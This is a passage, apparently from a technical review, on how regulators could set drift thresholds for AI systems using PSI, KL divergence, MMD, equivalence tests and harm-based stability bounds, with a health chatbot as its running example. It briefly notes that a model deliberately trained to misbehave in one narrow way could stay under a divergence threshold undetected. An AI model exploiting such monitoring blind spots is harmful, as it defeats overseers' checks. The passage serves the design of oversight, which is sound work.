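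The paper describes the ranges as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. It cites three works in support, on the statistical distribution of KL divergence, its maximum value for quantised data, and measures of mutual information, but these subjects have little to do with how often aircraft collide. The ranges are lenient by banking standards. For small shifts, PSI is about twice the KL divergence in either direction, so "excellent" ends at a PSI of about 0.1, where a bank would begin to investigate. "Fail" begins at a PSI of roughly 1, four times the level at which a bank might rebuild its model.

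Stefani and colleagues tried the ranges on 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft. The relative altitude of the two aircraft had a divergence of 1.04 nats and failed. The same data scored 0.17 on Cramér's V, which has its own bands, and was rated "good". They attribute the difference to empty bins, which KL divergence penalises heavily. To keep the result finite, they give each empty bin a probability of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or 0.09 nats, which is enough on its own to rule out the top rating. If the assigned probability were one in a billion, the same bin would add 0.16 nats.

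Much of the disagreement probably has a simpler cause, an extra division in the calculation of V. The paper's formula divides the chi-square statistic by the sample size, but its discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom as well. For small differences, KL divergence should be about half of V². The KL divergence for the distance between the aircraft was 0.024 nats, which implies a V of about 0.22, but the published value is 0.021. With 100 bins, the extra division would account for this tenfold gap. Under the printed formula, the altitude data would have a V of about 1.7 and would fail on both measures.

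Bands are therefore only as reliable as the exact calculation behind them. Stefani and colleagues consider their own bands provisional and want future ranges to be stricter for parameters that matter more to safety.

### Two proposals for certified limits

Two single-author proposals would go further and give each AI system a formal limit on drift. Fields's proposal, Clause AI-6, limits the KL divergence between the words a model produces now and those it produced when validated. The limit is the sum of two numbers. To get the first, the developer splits the model's validation output into windows, measures each window's divergence from the whole, and takes a high percentile of those divergences as the most a stable model should show. The second is a "governance risk margin", which ranges from 0.02 nats for defence to 0.20 nats for research.

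In an illustrative example of a medical chatbot, the two numbers are 0.025 and 0.03, which add up to a limit of 0.055 nats. The margin, 0.03, is more than half of the limit, and Fields assigns it by sector with a few words of explanation. For finance, the margin of 0.05 nats is "aligned with PSI thresholds", so part of the finance limit comes indirectly from Lewis's example.

The noise calculation also has a problem. Fields would monitor windows of 1,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens and report the largest divergence among them. By the proposal's formula, a chatbot that uses 8,000 different tokens would show about 0.008 nats of noise in the longest window but 0.08 in the middle one. Unless the developer corrected for this noise, an unchanged chatbot would exceed its limit.

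*Regulatory Drift Budget (RDB)* (Zadehnor, 2025) proposes a limit on accumulated drift for medical devices. A formula converts the current distance from the reference distribution, measured by MMD or a similar quantity, into a rate of added risk. The total added risk counts against the budget. Reaching a set fraction of the budget triggers an early warning. When the budget runs out, the manufacturer must make a change agreed in advance, such as retraining the model, and the count then returns to zero.

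The size of the budget follows from a tolerable chance of failure. If H₀ is the device's ordinary accumulated risk, B is the budget and κ converts drift into risk, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le 1 - e^{-H_0 - \kappa B}$$

Suppose a regulator accepts a 5% chance of failure and H₀ is 0.01. Since −ln 0.95 is 0.051, κB can be at most 0.051 − 0.01 = 0.041. If drift adds 0.0001 a day to κB, the budget lasts about 410 days.

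This is a better kind of justification than a customary band because someone can dispute each part of it. But it depends on κ, which the manufacturer would have to estimate from past failures, and Zadehnor acknowledges that these may be too rare to give a reliable figure. The bound also covers only one budget period, so a device that used up and reset its budget four times a year could accumulate four times the added risk. So far the evidence comes from simulations. In one simulation of software that reads heart traces, the budget ran out after about 240 days, while a PSI rule triggered after 300. PSI could be quicker for a sudden shift in a single variable.

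### The case for custom

Despite their weak origins, shared bands have practical advantages. GARP's *Probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index*, written for risk professionals, calls the calculation "easy and elegant", and anyone with two lists of percentages can do it. A supervisor can apply the same cut-off to many banks. Because the bands exist before anyone sees the data, a bank can't choose a convenient cut-off afterwards. Potgieter and colleagues similarly advise banks that use their method to fix its settings across all portfolios to prevent cherry-picking.

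These advantages hold only if the rule also fixes the bins and a minimum sample size. Otherwise, a PSI of 0.15 could be noise at a small lender and a substantial change at a large one. A customary cut-off is also easier to defend when exceeding it leads to an inquiry, as in Lewis's middle band, than when it forces a company to withdraw a product.

A bank can at least check whether the customary cut-offs work, because a year later it knows which borrowers defaulted. The health authority would have no such record for the chatbot unless it regularly checked a sample of answers. If it adopted the banks' bands, it would have to rebuild the chatbot because its PSI is 0.27. It would also have to rebuild the second chatbot, which had the same rise in sleep questions, even though its share of wrong answers fell.

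## Can a statistical test set the threshold?

A statistical test can show that a shift is larger than chance would usually produce, but not that it is large enough to matter. The smallest shift that counts as significant depends mainly on how much data there is. For the chatbot's share of dose questions, that shift is 16 percentage points with 50 questions from each period and about 0.3 points with 100,000 from each. Equivalence testing treats a system as changed until the data show otherwise. This is a better starting point for a regulator, but someone must first choose a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. Drug regulators chose theirs by judging what difference in blood levels would matter to patients.

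### Shuffling the samples

The critical value of a test is the result above which a difference counts as statistically significant. Gretton and colleagues derived critical values for MMD from mathematical bounds and from large-sample theory. A popular alternative is the permutation test, which needs only the two samples. Suppose the health authority has 200 questions from approval, 20 of them about doses, and 200 from last month, 60 of them about doses. It would take these steps:

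1. Calculate the MMD between the two samples, which is 0.283 with the same-kind kernel.
2. Pool all 400 questions, shuffle them and deal them into two new groups of 200.
3. Calculate the MMD between the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled values.
5. Count how many of the 1,000 values, including the original, are at least as large as the original.

That count divided by 1,000 is the p-value. If nothing has changed, the labels "approval" and "last month" are interchangeable, so the original split should look like any other. Here the shuffled groups would be at least 0.13 apart only about 3% of the time and would almost never reach 0.283, so the p-value would be 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles can give.

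Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* that this procedure keeps false alarms to the chosen rate at any sample size. The guarantee assumes that the questions are independent. If one parent sends ten questions about paracetamol in an evening, shuffling scatters them across both groups, so the authority will underestimate how much the mix of questions varies from month to month.

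A p-value of 0.001 means that if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would appear in about one test in 1,000. It is not the probability that nothing has changed, and it does not measure the size of the change.

### Counting the time between false alarms

A monthly test at the 5% level gives one false alarm every 20 months on average, which an authority could tolerate. The same test run hourly gives about 440 a year. For continuous monitoring, statisticians therefore often set the expected run time, the average time until the first false alarm if nothing changes.

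Seldon's *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the documentation for a widely available software tool, describes how this works with MMD. The user supplies reference data, an expected run time and a window size. As each data point arrives, the software calculates the squared MMD between the reference data and the most recent window, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a critical value. The software finds the critical values beforehand by simulating long runs in which nothing changes. A smaller window lets it react quickly to severe drift but makes it worse at detecting slight drift.

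Earlier methods used one critical value throughout. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) shows that the usual approximations for choosing this value can miss the intended run time before a false alarm by a wide margin. The paper's method varies the critical value over time so that the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step.

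Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day and the authority will accept one false alarm every 100 days on average. The expected run time is then 100,000 questions, so Seldon's advice implies at least a million simulated runs. The first false alarm would still come within 69 days half of the time.

The expected run time is easier to justify than a value of MMD, because the authority can work it out from the number of reviews its staff can handle. But it determines only how often false alarms occur. Two monitors with the same expected run time can have very different critical values if their window sizes differ, and neither value depends on how a missed change would affect patients.

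### Detectable and important

The table gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level in a permutation test, if dose questions make up 10% of the two samples combined.

| Questions from each period | Smallest significant difference in the share of dose questions | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 percentage points | 0.23 |
| 200 | 7 points | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 points | 0.017 |
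| 100,000 | 0.26 points | 0.0037 |

With 100,000 questions from each period, a rise from 10% to 10.4% would usually be statistically significant, although it would hardly affect anyone. No two months are exactly alike, so a busy chatbot would fail such a test almost every time.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose questions about overdoses triple from 1% to 3%, and two samples of 200 match these rates exactly, with two such questions at approval and six last month. The p-value is 0.28, so the test would not raise an alarm. An authority would be wrong to treat this as evidence of stability, and a developer who wanted to avoid reviews would have a reason to keep few logs.

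A significance test avoids the false alarms that a fixed PSI cut-off gives in small samples, but neither method takes account of the consequences of the shift.

### One letter in, one token out

An experiment on commercial language models shows that a test can detect changes far too small to matter. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) wanted a cheap way to find out whether a company has changed a model it rents out online. They send the model a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply. Some companies also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the token itself.

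The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because the company processes requests in batches and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore repeat the request and average the log-probability of each token. They then take the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods and use a permutation test to calculate the p-value.

To measure the method's sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, or 290 altered models. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, each on a single conversation. Others had random noise added to their parameters or some parameters removed. They compared the method with Gao and colleagues' MMD test, which uses the wording of answers, and with a test that uses 100 algebra questions. AUC here is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one.

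| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on the wording of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is clear. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It could also reliably detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's parameters, while the MMD test needed half of them to be removed. All three methods were less able to detect LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the parameters about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

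One step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation is very unlikely to make a chatbot more dangerous. If the health authority required a new assessment after every statistically significant result, it would have to reassess the chatbot after changes that no patient could notice.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real services hourly for more than four months, making about 375,000 comparisons. A 5% significance level alone would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when the difference was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service. A difference of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average (geometric mean). They chose both cut-offs for practical reasons and had no record of real changes to check them against.

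The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at seven companies. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted companies, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two added that it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that companies should disclose any systematic change, because even a small one can prevent researchers from reproducing a result. They also suggest using alerts to decide when to run more expensive tests. Detectability is a reasonable criterion for a duty to disclose, since a notice takes little work. Repeating a whole assessment takes much more work, so a duty to do that needs a criterion based on the size of the change.

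### Reversing the burden

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, so weak data favour the developer. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the system has changed by at least some margin, θ. The developer has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption:

$$H_0: \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) \ge \theta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) < \theta$$

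Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, develop such a test for MMD using the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the data. The authority draws 200 questions, with replacement, from the 200 it collected at approval, and calculates the MMD between this resample and the original sample. It does the same with last month's questions and adds the two distances. After many repetitions, it takes the 95th percentile of these sums, η₉₅, as an allowance for sampling error. The chatbot passes if

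$$\text{measured MMD} + \eta_{95} < \theta$$

By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two true distributions is at most the measured distance plus the distance of each sample from its own distribution. If the measured distance plus a generous allowance for the other two is less than θ, the true distance is probably less than θ too. With large samples, a system whose true distance is θ or more passes at most 5% of the time.

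Liu and Gandy also examine a simpler test that assumes the estimate follows a normal distribution. It more often passes systems that have not changed, but it can also pass too many that have, especially when the margin is small. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, they mixed a growing share of 3s into a set of 1s. Only the bootstrapped test kept its error rate within the limit.

Suppose the authority tolerates a change of five percentage points in the share of dose questions, which is an MMD of 0.071. With 50 questions from each period, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.19, which already exceeds that limit, so the chatbot cannot pass even if it is perfectly stable. With about 900 from each period, an unchanged chatbot would pass 80% of the time. Under this test, a developer with a stable system gains from collecting more data, and one who keeps few logs faces a review.

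### A margin that depends on the sample

The five-point margin was an assumption, and the test cannot supply a better one. Liu and Gandy call the margin a crucial design choice and propose a way to calculate it from the test's power, which is the probability that a sufficiently similar system passes:

$$\theta = \theta' + \eta_{95} + \eta_{80}$$

Here θ′ is the largest true distance at which the system should still pass at least 80% of the time, and η₈₀ is the 80th percentile of the same bootstrapped sums. Liu and Gandy set θ′ to zero in the experiments with images and with simple normal distributions, so the rule gives a margin at which an unchanged system passes at least 80% of the time.

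They prove that the distance between a sample and its own distribution shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. When θ′ is zero, the margin shrinks at the same rate. For the chatbot, the margin is an MMD of roughly 0.33 with 50 questions from each period, 0.16 with 200 and 0.007 with 100,000. These margins correspond to shifts of 23 points, 12 points and half a point in the share of dose questions. The pharmacies' shift of 20 points is within the first margin but exceeds the other two, although its effect on patients is the same in every case.

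This margin also makes the result depend on the number of questions sampled. The chatbot passes if the measured MMD plus η₉₅ is less than η₉₅ + η₈₀, which is true whenever the measured MMD is less than η₈₀. The authority is therefore only comparing the measured distance with sampling noise, as in an ordinary significance test. If dose questions rose from 10% to 10.4%, the chatbot would probably pass with 200 questions and fail with 100,000.

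The rule is more useful for planning a study. If the authority wants a margin of five points and the rule gives 12 for the sample it has, it needs more data. The authority can also set θ′ above zero to represent a shift it considers harmless, and the margin then approaches θ′ as the sample grows. But the rule doesn't help it choose θ′. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that margins chosen this way need a more intuitive interpretation, and point to drug testing, where regulators define equivalence through biological criteria.

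### How drug regulators chose a margin

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States must show that it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the active ingredient reaches the body at about the same rate and to the same extent. The company usually does not have to repeat the original trials. The FDA's *General Guidances* reject ordinary significance tests for showing bioequivalence and require a form of equivalence test.

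Volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and the company measures the peak concentration in their blood and the total exposure over time. Under the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages should usually lie between 80% and 125%. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. A generic with a measured ratio of 105% and an interval of 97% to 114% passes. One with a measured ratio of 100% but an interval of 78% to 128% fails because the study was too imprecise.

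The limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, at −0.223 and 0.223, although they look lopsided. In 1991, an FDA advisory committee recommended that companies compare ratios instead of differences. Taking logarithms turns a ratio into a difference that standard methods can handle.

The 20% figure began as a judgement. *Where Did the 80-125% Bioequivalence Criteria Come From*, published by the drug-development software and consulting company Certara, calls the basis for the range "arbitrary … sort of". It explains that the FDA and other regulators decided that differences in exposure of up to 20% are not clinically significant. The FDA's own guidance also describes the range and the level of significance as judgements by its Division of Bioequivalence. Citeline's *FDA Standard of 20 Adequate to Assure Bioequivalence of Generics* reports that a task force found the 20% standard adequate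 but saw some merit in 10% as extra assurance.

The judgement is defensible because it concerns a quantity doctors understand. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* identifies the main assumption, that similar concentrations in the blood lead to similar concentrations where the drug acts, and so to similar effects in patients. Researchers can test that assumption for a particular drug, and a doctor can argue that 20% is too much for one medicine and unimportant for another. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance in May, includes separate methods for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in exposure can cause serious harm, and for drugs whose absorption varies widely.

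The FDA also sets the margin first and then works out the sample size, whereas Liu and Gandy's rule derives the margin from the sample. Under the 2001 guidance, a study with a common design and 80% power needs 12 volunteers if a drug's effect on blood levels varies little within each person, and 108 if it varies a lot. The limits are 80% to 125% in both cases.

Bioequivalence tests compare averages, a weakness that AI regulators would share. According to the 2001 guidance, even when two products have identical averages, about 10% of people could have a personal ratio outside 80% to 125% if individual responses differ enough. The guidance offered stricter methods that account for this variation, but still recommended comparing averages in most studies.

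The comparison with AI fails at an earlier stage, because the limits on differences in blood levels apply to products that already have a great deal in common. According to the FDA's *Orange Book Preface*, pharmacists can substitute one product for another with full confidence only if both contain identical amounts of the same active ingredient in the same dosage form and meet standards for quality, labelling and manufacturing. A small difference in blood levels is reassuring because so little else can differ. Replacing the chatbot's language model is like replacing the active ingredient. A small MMD between the old and new answers would be much weaker evidence of safety, because nobody has established how MMD relates to the effects on patients.

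The European Medicines Agency's rule for when to require a study is easier to adapt to AI. EMA's *Clinical pharmacology and pharmacokinetics* says that a company generally needs a bioequivalence study if the product it will sell differs from the one in its final trials in a way that may affect absorption. The margin then determines whether the product passes. A rule for AI could similarly use a sensitive detector to decide when to test a system and a separate margin to judge the result.

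### Three possible answers

A regulator with a threshold still has to allow for uncertainty in the measured distance. Haynes (2026), in *Adaptive Domain Models*, proposes a rule with three outcomes. The operator calculates an interval for the true KL divergence and prepares a replacement model only if the whole interval lies above the threshold. If the whole interval lies at or below the threshold, the operator does nothing. If the interval spans the threshold, the operator collects more data or follows a fallback agreed in advance.

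Haynes illustrates the rule with a sensor whose readings follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, so the divergence is again half the square of the change in the average. The example uses 10,000 readings, intervals with 99.7% coverage and a threshold of 0.1 nats, which is purely illustrative:

| Measured change in the average | Estimated KL divergence (nats) | Interval | Decision |
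|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.014 to 0.026 | No action |
| 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.087 to 0.115 | Undecided |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.110 to 0.140 | Prepare a replacement |

A simple threshold would have required action in the undecided case, because the estimate of 0.101 is just above 0.1. The operator would need about 1.2 million readings to settle that case, assuming the estimate stayed the same. Collecting that many is rarely worthwhile, since a system so close to the threshold is about as acceptable as one exactly on it. The intervals apply to one check at a time, and Haynes notes that repeated monitoring needs wider intervals or a limit on the total risk of error.

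The rule combines an ordinary test with an equivalence test. Whoever wants action must show that the whole interval lies above the threshold, as in an ordinary test. To carry on, someone must show that the whole interval lies below it, as in an equivalence test. If the interval includes the threshold, the fallback determines who bears the burden of proof.

The health authority could easily get an undecided result. Suppose it sets a threshold of 0.1 nats, treats the 10% share of dose questions at approval as exact, and finds 60 dose questions in a sample of 200. The estimated divergence is 0.154 nats, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.25, which includes the threshold. With 600 dose questions in a sample of 2,000, the whole interval, 0.13 to 0.18, would be above the threshold, and the authority would have to act. While the authority collects the other 1,800 questions, a cautious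 fallback would be to have a pharmacist check any advice the chatbot gives about doses.

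## Can a threshold be derived from the harm that is tolerable?

A regulator can derive a threshold from the harm it will tolerate, provided that it can measure the harm and that the right answers stay the same. If a chatbot gets 2% of questions wrong and the regulator will accept 5%, a shift in the questions with a KL divergence below 0.016 nats cannot push the error rate above 5%. Many larger shifts would do no harm, so the threshold is more useful for ruling out harm than for detecting it. A small KL divergence also gives little protection against rare disasters, because a shift of 0.1 nats per answer can raise the probability of an output from one in a million to one in 84. The regulator could instead monitor errors directly, which is more accurate but requires correct answers, and these often come late.

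### How much harm a divergence allows

Suppose the developer replaces the chatbot's language model, and the health authority measures a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per answer between the old model and the new one. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on total variation (TV), the largest change in the probability of any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

If the KL divergence between two distributions is 0.1 nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most about 22 percentage points. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference to the square root of half the divergence. The share of wrong answers on a fixed list of questions is the probability of an event, so it cannot rise by more than about 22 points either. The limit holds whichever distribution comes first in the divergence. At 2 nats it reaches 100 points and is no longer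 useful.

Under the inequality, a small tolerance requires a very small threshold. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it in the form D ≥ 2 TV², so halving the tolerated change cuts the threshold to a quarter. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) solves a similar bound for the largest KL divergence that keeps a change in variance within 0.01, which is at most 0.0000056 nats.

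For a particular event, the authority can get a sharper limit by reducing everything to two outcomes: the event happens or it does not. Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence. If the event had probability q at approval and has probability p later, then, with the later distribution first,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \ge p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The highest possible p is the value at which the right side equals the measured divergence. For 0.1 nats, the limits are:

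| Probability at approval | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Exact limit, new model first | Exact limit, old model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| 10% | 32% | 26% | 28% |
| 1% | 23% | 8% | 13% |
| One in a million | 22% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for an event with a probability near one half, but far too loose for a rare one. Even the exact limit allows an alarming increase in a rare event. If an output's probability rises from one in a million to 1.2%, the two terms of the KL divergence are 0.012 × ln(12,000) = 0.113 and −0.012, which add up to about 0.1. For a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a day, an output that used to appear once in ten days could therefore appear about 1,200 times a day.

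The limit is eight times as high when the old model comes first in the divergence. This is because the old model almost never produces the rare output, so an increase in that output's frequency adds almost nothing to the divergence directly.

A per-token threshold can hide the same problem. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token raises perplexity by only 0.1%, but over a 500-token answer it adds up to 0.5 nats. If the divergence is computed with the new model first, 0.5 nats is enough for the one-in-a-million output to reach a probability of about 5%.

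These figures are upper limits, which an update would reach only if all of its divergence came from a single kind of output. Most updates also change the wording of harmless answers. Someone who deliberately trained a model to misbehave in one way could come much closer to the limit, and an evaluator could not detect this from the divergence alone.

A threshold low enough to prevent this would be impractical. The authority would need a limit of 0.000014 nats per answer to keep the output's rate below one in 100,000. Even if it knew which output to look for, it would have to check about 210,000 answers, on average, to reach 20-to-1 odds that the rate had risen to one in 100,000.

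### Small distances and bad tails

A regulator may care less about how often a chatbot fails than about how bad its worst answer will be. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study forecasts of this worst case. To make such a forecast, a developer gives each test question a risk score for how close the system comes to failing, then extrapolates from the highest scores to the far larger number of questions that users will ask.

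A small distance between the test and deployment distributions provably cannot guarantee a good forecast at every deployment size. This holds even when limits are set on both the KL divergence, with deployment first, and the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For any limits above zero, any gap, however large, and every sufficiently large number of questions N, some pair of distributions stays within both limits but differs by at least that gap in the score that one question in N exceeds.

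The construction is short. Let the test scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that one question in N scores above ln N. For deployment, mix in a copy of the same distribution, moved up by ln N + G, with a weight of 2/N. At least two questions in N now score above ln N + G, so the one-in-N score has risen by at least G. The distances are nevertheless tiny:

$$D \le \frac{3}{N}\ln(1+2e^{G}) \qquad W_1 \le \frac{2(\ln N + G)}{N}$$

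With N at one million and G at 10, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, which only one test question in 22 billion would reach. The KL divergence is at most 0.000032 nats, and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.000048.

The proof relies on N being large. For a fixed N, a small enough KL divergence limits the gap, and Schwarzer and Niekum note that their result does not rule out a very cautious forecast. As a remedy, they propose limiting the ratio of the two tails directly. If every high score is at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the one-in-a-million score in deployment is no higher than the one-in-ten-million score in testing. That ratio is hard to establish for scores too rare to appear in either sample.

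A small distance can also allow a large change in the average loss over the worst cases. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) bounds this change by the Wasserstein distance divided by the share of cases being averaged. For the worst 1%, the bound is 100 times the distance. For the worst millionth, it is a million times the distance, so a distance of 0.000048 still allows the average to rise by 48. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that with total variation the bound can depend on a fractional power of the distance. If the power is one half, reducing the distance to a hundredth reduces the possible change only to a tenth.

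### Starting from the tolerable loss

All of these calculations start with a distance and give the harm it permits. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (2026) likewise finds the worst average result within a KL divergence limit that someone still has to choose.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, reverse the calculation. They start with y, the highest average loss that is tolerable, and find the smallest shift that could produce it. They call this the system's stability. If Q is the reference distribution, P is any later distribution and R is the loss on a question, then

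$$I_y = \min_P \{\, D(P\,\|\,Q) : \mathrm{E}_P[R] \ge y \,\}$$

They argue that analysts can draw on experience to choose a tolerable error rate or amount of money, but have little basis for choosing a number of nats. They compare their approach to the debate about smoking and lung cancer, where the link was convincing because only an implausibly strong hidden cause could have explained it away.

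Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of questions wrong and the authority will tolerate 5%. The two-outcome formula gives 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.98) = 0.016 nats per question. Other tolerances give these thresholds:

| Tolerated error rate | Threshold (nats per question) | Threshold from Pinsker's inequality | Increase in the share of questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | 1.5 times |
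| 5% | 0.016 | 0.0018 | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 0.084 | 0.013 | 5 times |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.065 | 10 times |

Pinsker's inequality would make the 5% threshold nine times stricter than necessary. The customary bands from credit scoring would be far too lenient in this case. If the authority sorted questions into those the chatbot gets right and those it gets wrong, PSI would be only 0.028 when errors reached 5%, well inside the band that requires no action.

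For losses that take more than two values, the smallest harmful shift multiplies the probability of each question by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss:

$$P^*(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\lambda R(x)}}{\mathrm{E}_Q[e^{\lambda R}]}$$

The number λ is whatever makes the average loss under P* equal to y. To see why nothing smaller will do, take any other distribution P and split its divergence from Q into parts:

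$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = D(P\,\|\,P^*) + \lambda\,\mathrm{E}_P[R] - \ln \mathrm{E}_Q[e^{\lambda R}]$$

The first term is never negative, and the average loss in the second is at least y, so every harmful shift has a divergence of at least λy − ln E_Q[e^{λR}]. P* has exactly this divergence. In the 5% example, λ is 0.947, which again gives 0.016 nats. An analyst can compute this minimum using only a sample of losses from the reference period and a search for the best value of λ.

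### Limiting what can shift

The threshold of 0.016 nats assumes that users could shift towards exactly the questions that the chatbot gets wrong. This is very pessimistic, because users don't know which questions those are. Namkoong and colleagues also propose a milder version in which only some characteristics can shift. In one example, a model uses 396 facts about people on low incomes to predict whether they have recently visited a doctor. Only ten of the facts, such as years of education and working hours, can change in distribution, and the model's average error stays fixed for people who have the same values for those ten.

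The original chatbot gets 2% of symptom questions and 10% of dose questions wrong, or 2.8% overall. Suppose the authority will tolerate 4% and assumes that only the balance between the two kinds can change. Errors reach 4% when dose questions make up a quarter of the total, so the threshold is a divergence of 0.092 nats. If any question could become more common, the threshold would be 0.0023 nats, about a fortieth of that.

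The second chatbot gets 1% of sleep questions and 3% of all others wrong, so its overall error rate can't exceed 3% whatever the mix of questions, and it needs no threshold. Thresholds derived from each chatbot's own errors can therefore separate the two cases, which no single threshold could. But they require a stronger assumption, that the error rate for each type of question stays the same. If more of the dose questions concern small children, whose doses are harder to get right, errors can exceed 4% even though the share of dose questions hasn't changed.

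Stability can also help a regulator or developer choose between designs. In a simulation of a queue with three kinds of job, Namkoong and colleagues compared a neural network's scheduling policy with a simple classical rule. The network had a slightly lower average cost, 1,869 against 1,904. But a shift of 0.225 nats could raise it to about 3,700, while the simple rule's cost would reach that level only with a shift of 0.236 nats. The difference is small, but the simple rule also did better in five simulated changes, including a sudden surge in arrivals.

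Spini applies the same optimisation to experiments and asks how different a population would have to be for a finding to disappear. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery that gave uninsured people on low incomes the option of public health insurance. The option made people 5.8 percentage points less likely to have out-of-pocket medical expenses. Spini estimates that removing that effect would take a shift of 0.327 nats in characteristics such as age, education and smoking. The finding that people used more prescriptions could disappear after a shift of only 0.054 nats.

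Spini then estimated how far the eligible population of each US state was from the people in the experiment. On the five characteristics that census data record, 24 states were within the limit of 0.327 nats. The census data did not include the sixth characteristic, smoking, which served as a measure of health. If smoking added as much divergence as the other five together, only Oregon, Colorado and Washington would remain within the limit. A regulator likewise cannot measure the shift in any trait of users that it does not record.

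The calculation also shows which change to watch for. In the least favourable population for the finding on expenses, the share of smokers falls from 64% to 54%, a larger change than in any other characteristic. For the chatbot, the least favourable change is a rise in dose questions, which the authority could count directly. *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) uses a similar approach for algorithms that sort data into groups, and finds the smallest shift that could split a group or merge two.

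### False alarms and missed harm

Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm means assuming that every shift goes in the worst direction. If the pharmacies remove their link and dose questions disappear, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. That exceeds the threshold of 0.092, even though the error rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. A divergence above the threshold therefore shows only that the harm is possible, while one below it rules the harm out if the assumptions hold.

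The threshold also depends on a measured loss. Suppose the authority checks 1,000 answers at approval and finds 20 errors. The true error rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 3.1%, so the threshold for a 5% tolerance could be from 0.031 down to 0.005 nats. Spini recommends focusing on the lower end of the range, because an estimate that is too high overstates how robust a finding is. Namkoong and colleagues prove that estimates get worse as the tolerated loss rises, because they depend on rarer cases.

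The worst failures may not appear in the reference data. If the authority's sample contained no fatal advice, the formula would imply that no shift could produce any. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which a catastrophe lies outside the reference distribution. A worst case limited by KL divergence assigns the catastrophe zero probability, so the worst case looks almost as safe as the original situation. Using Wasserstein distance as the limit instead allows the catastrophe some probability, which makes the worst case in the example about a hundred times as bad.

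Wasserstein distance also allows a threshold in familiar units. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a model's later loss by combining the distance with a certified limit on how sharply the model's output responds to its input. Suppose the expected error of the glucose tool changes by at most 2 percentage points for each mmol/L. If the authority tolerates a rise of 3 points, the threshold is 1.5 mmol/L. But the calculation requires a reliable limit on sensitivity, and no such limit exists if the error rate jumps at a diagnostic cut-off. Like the MMD bound in TRACE, it also assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same.

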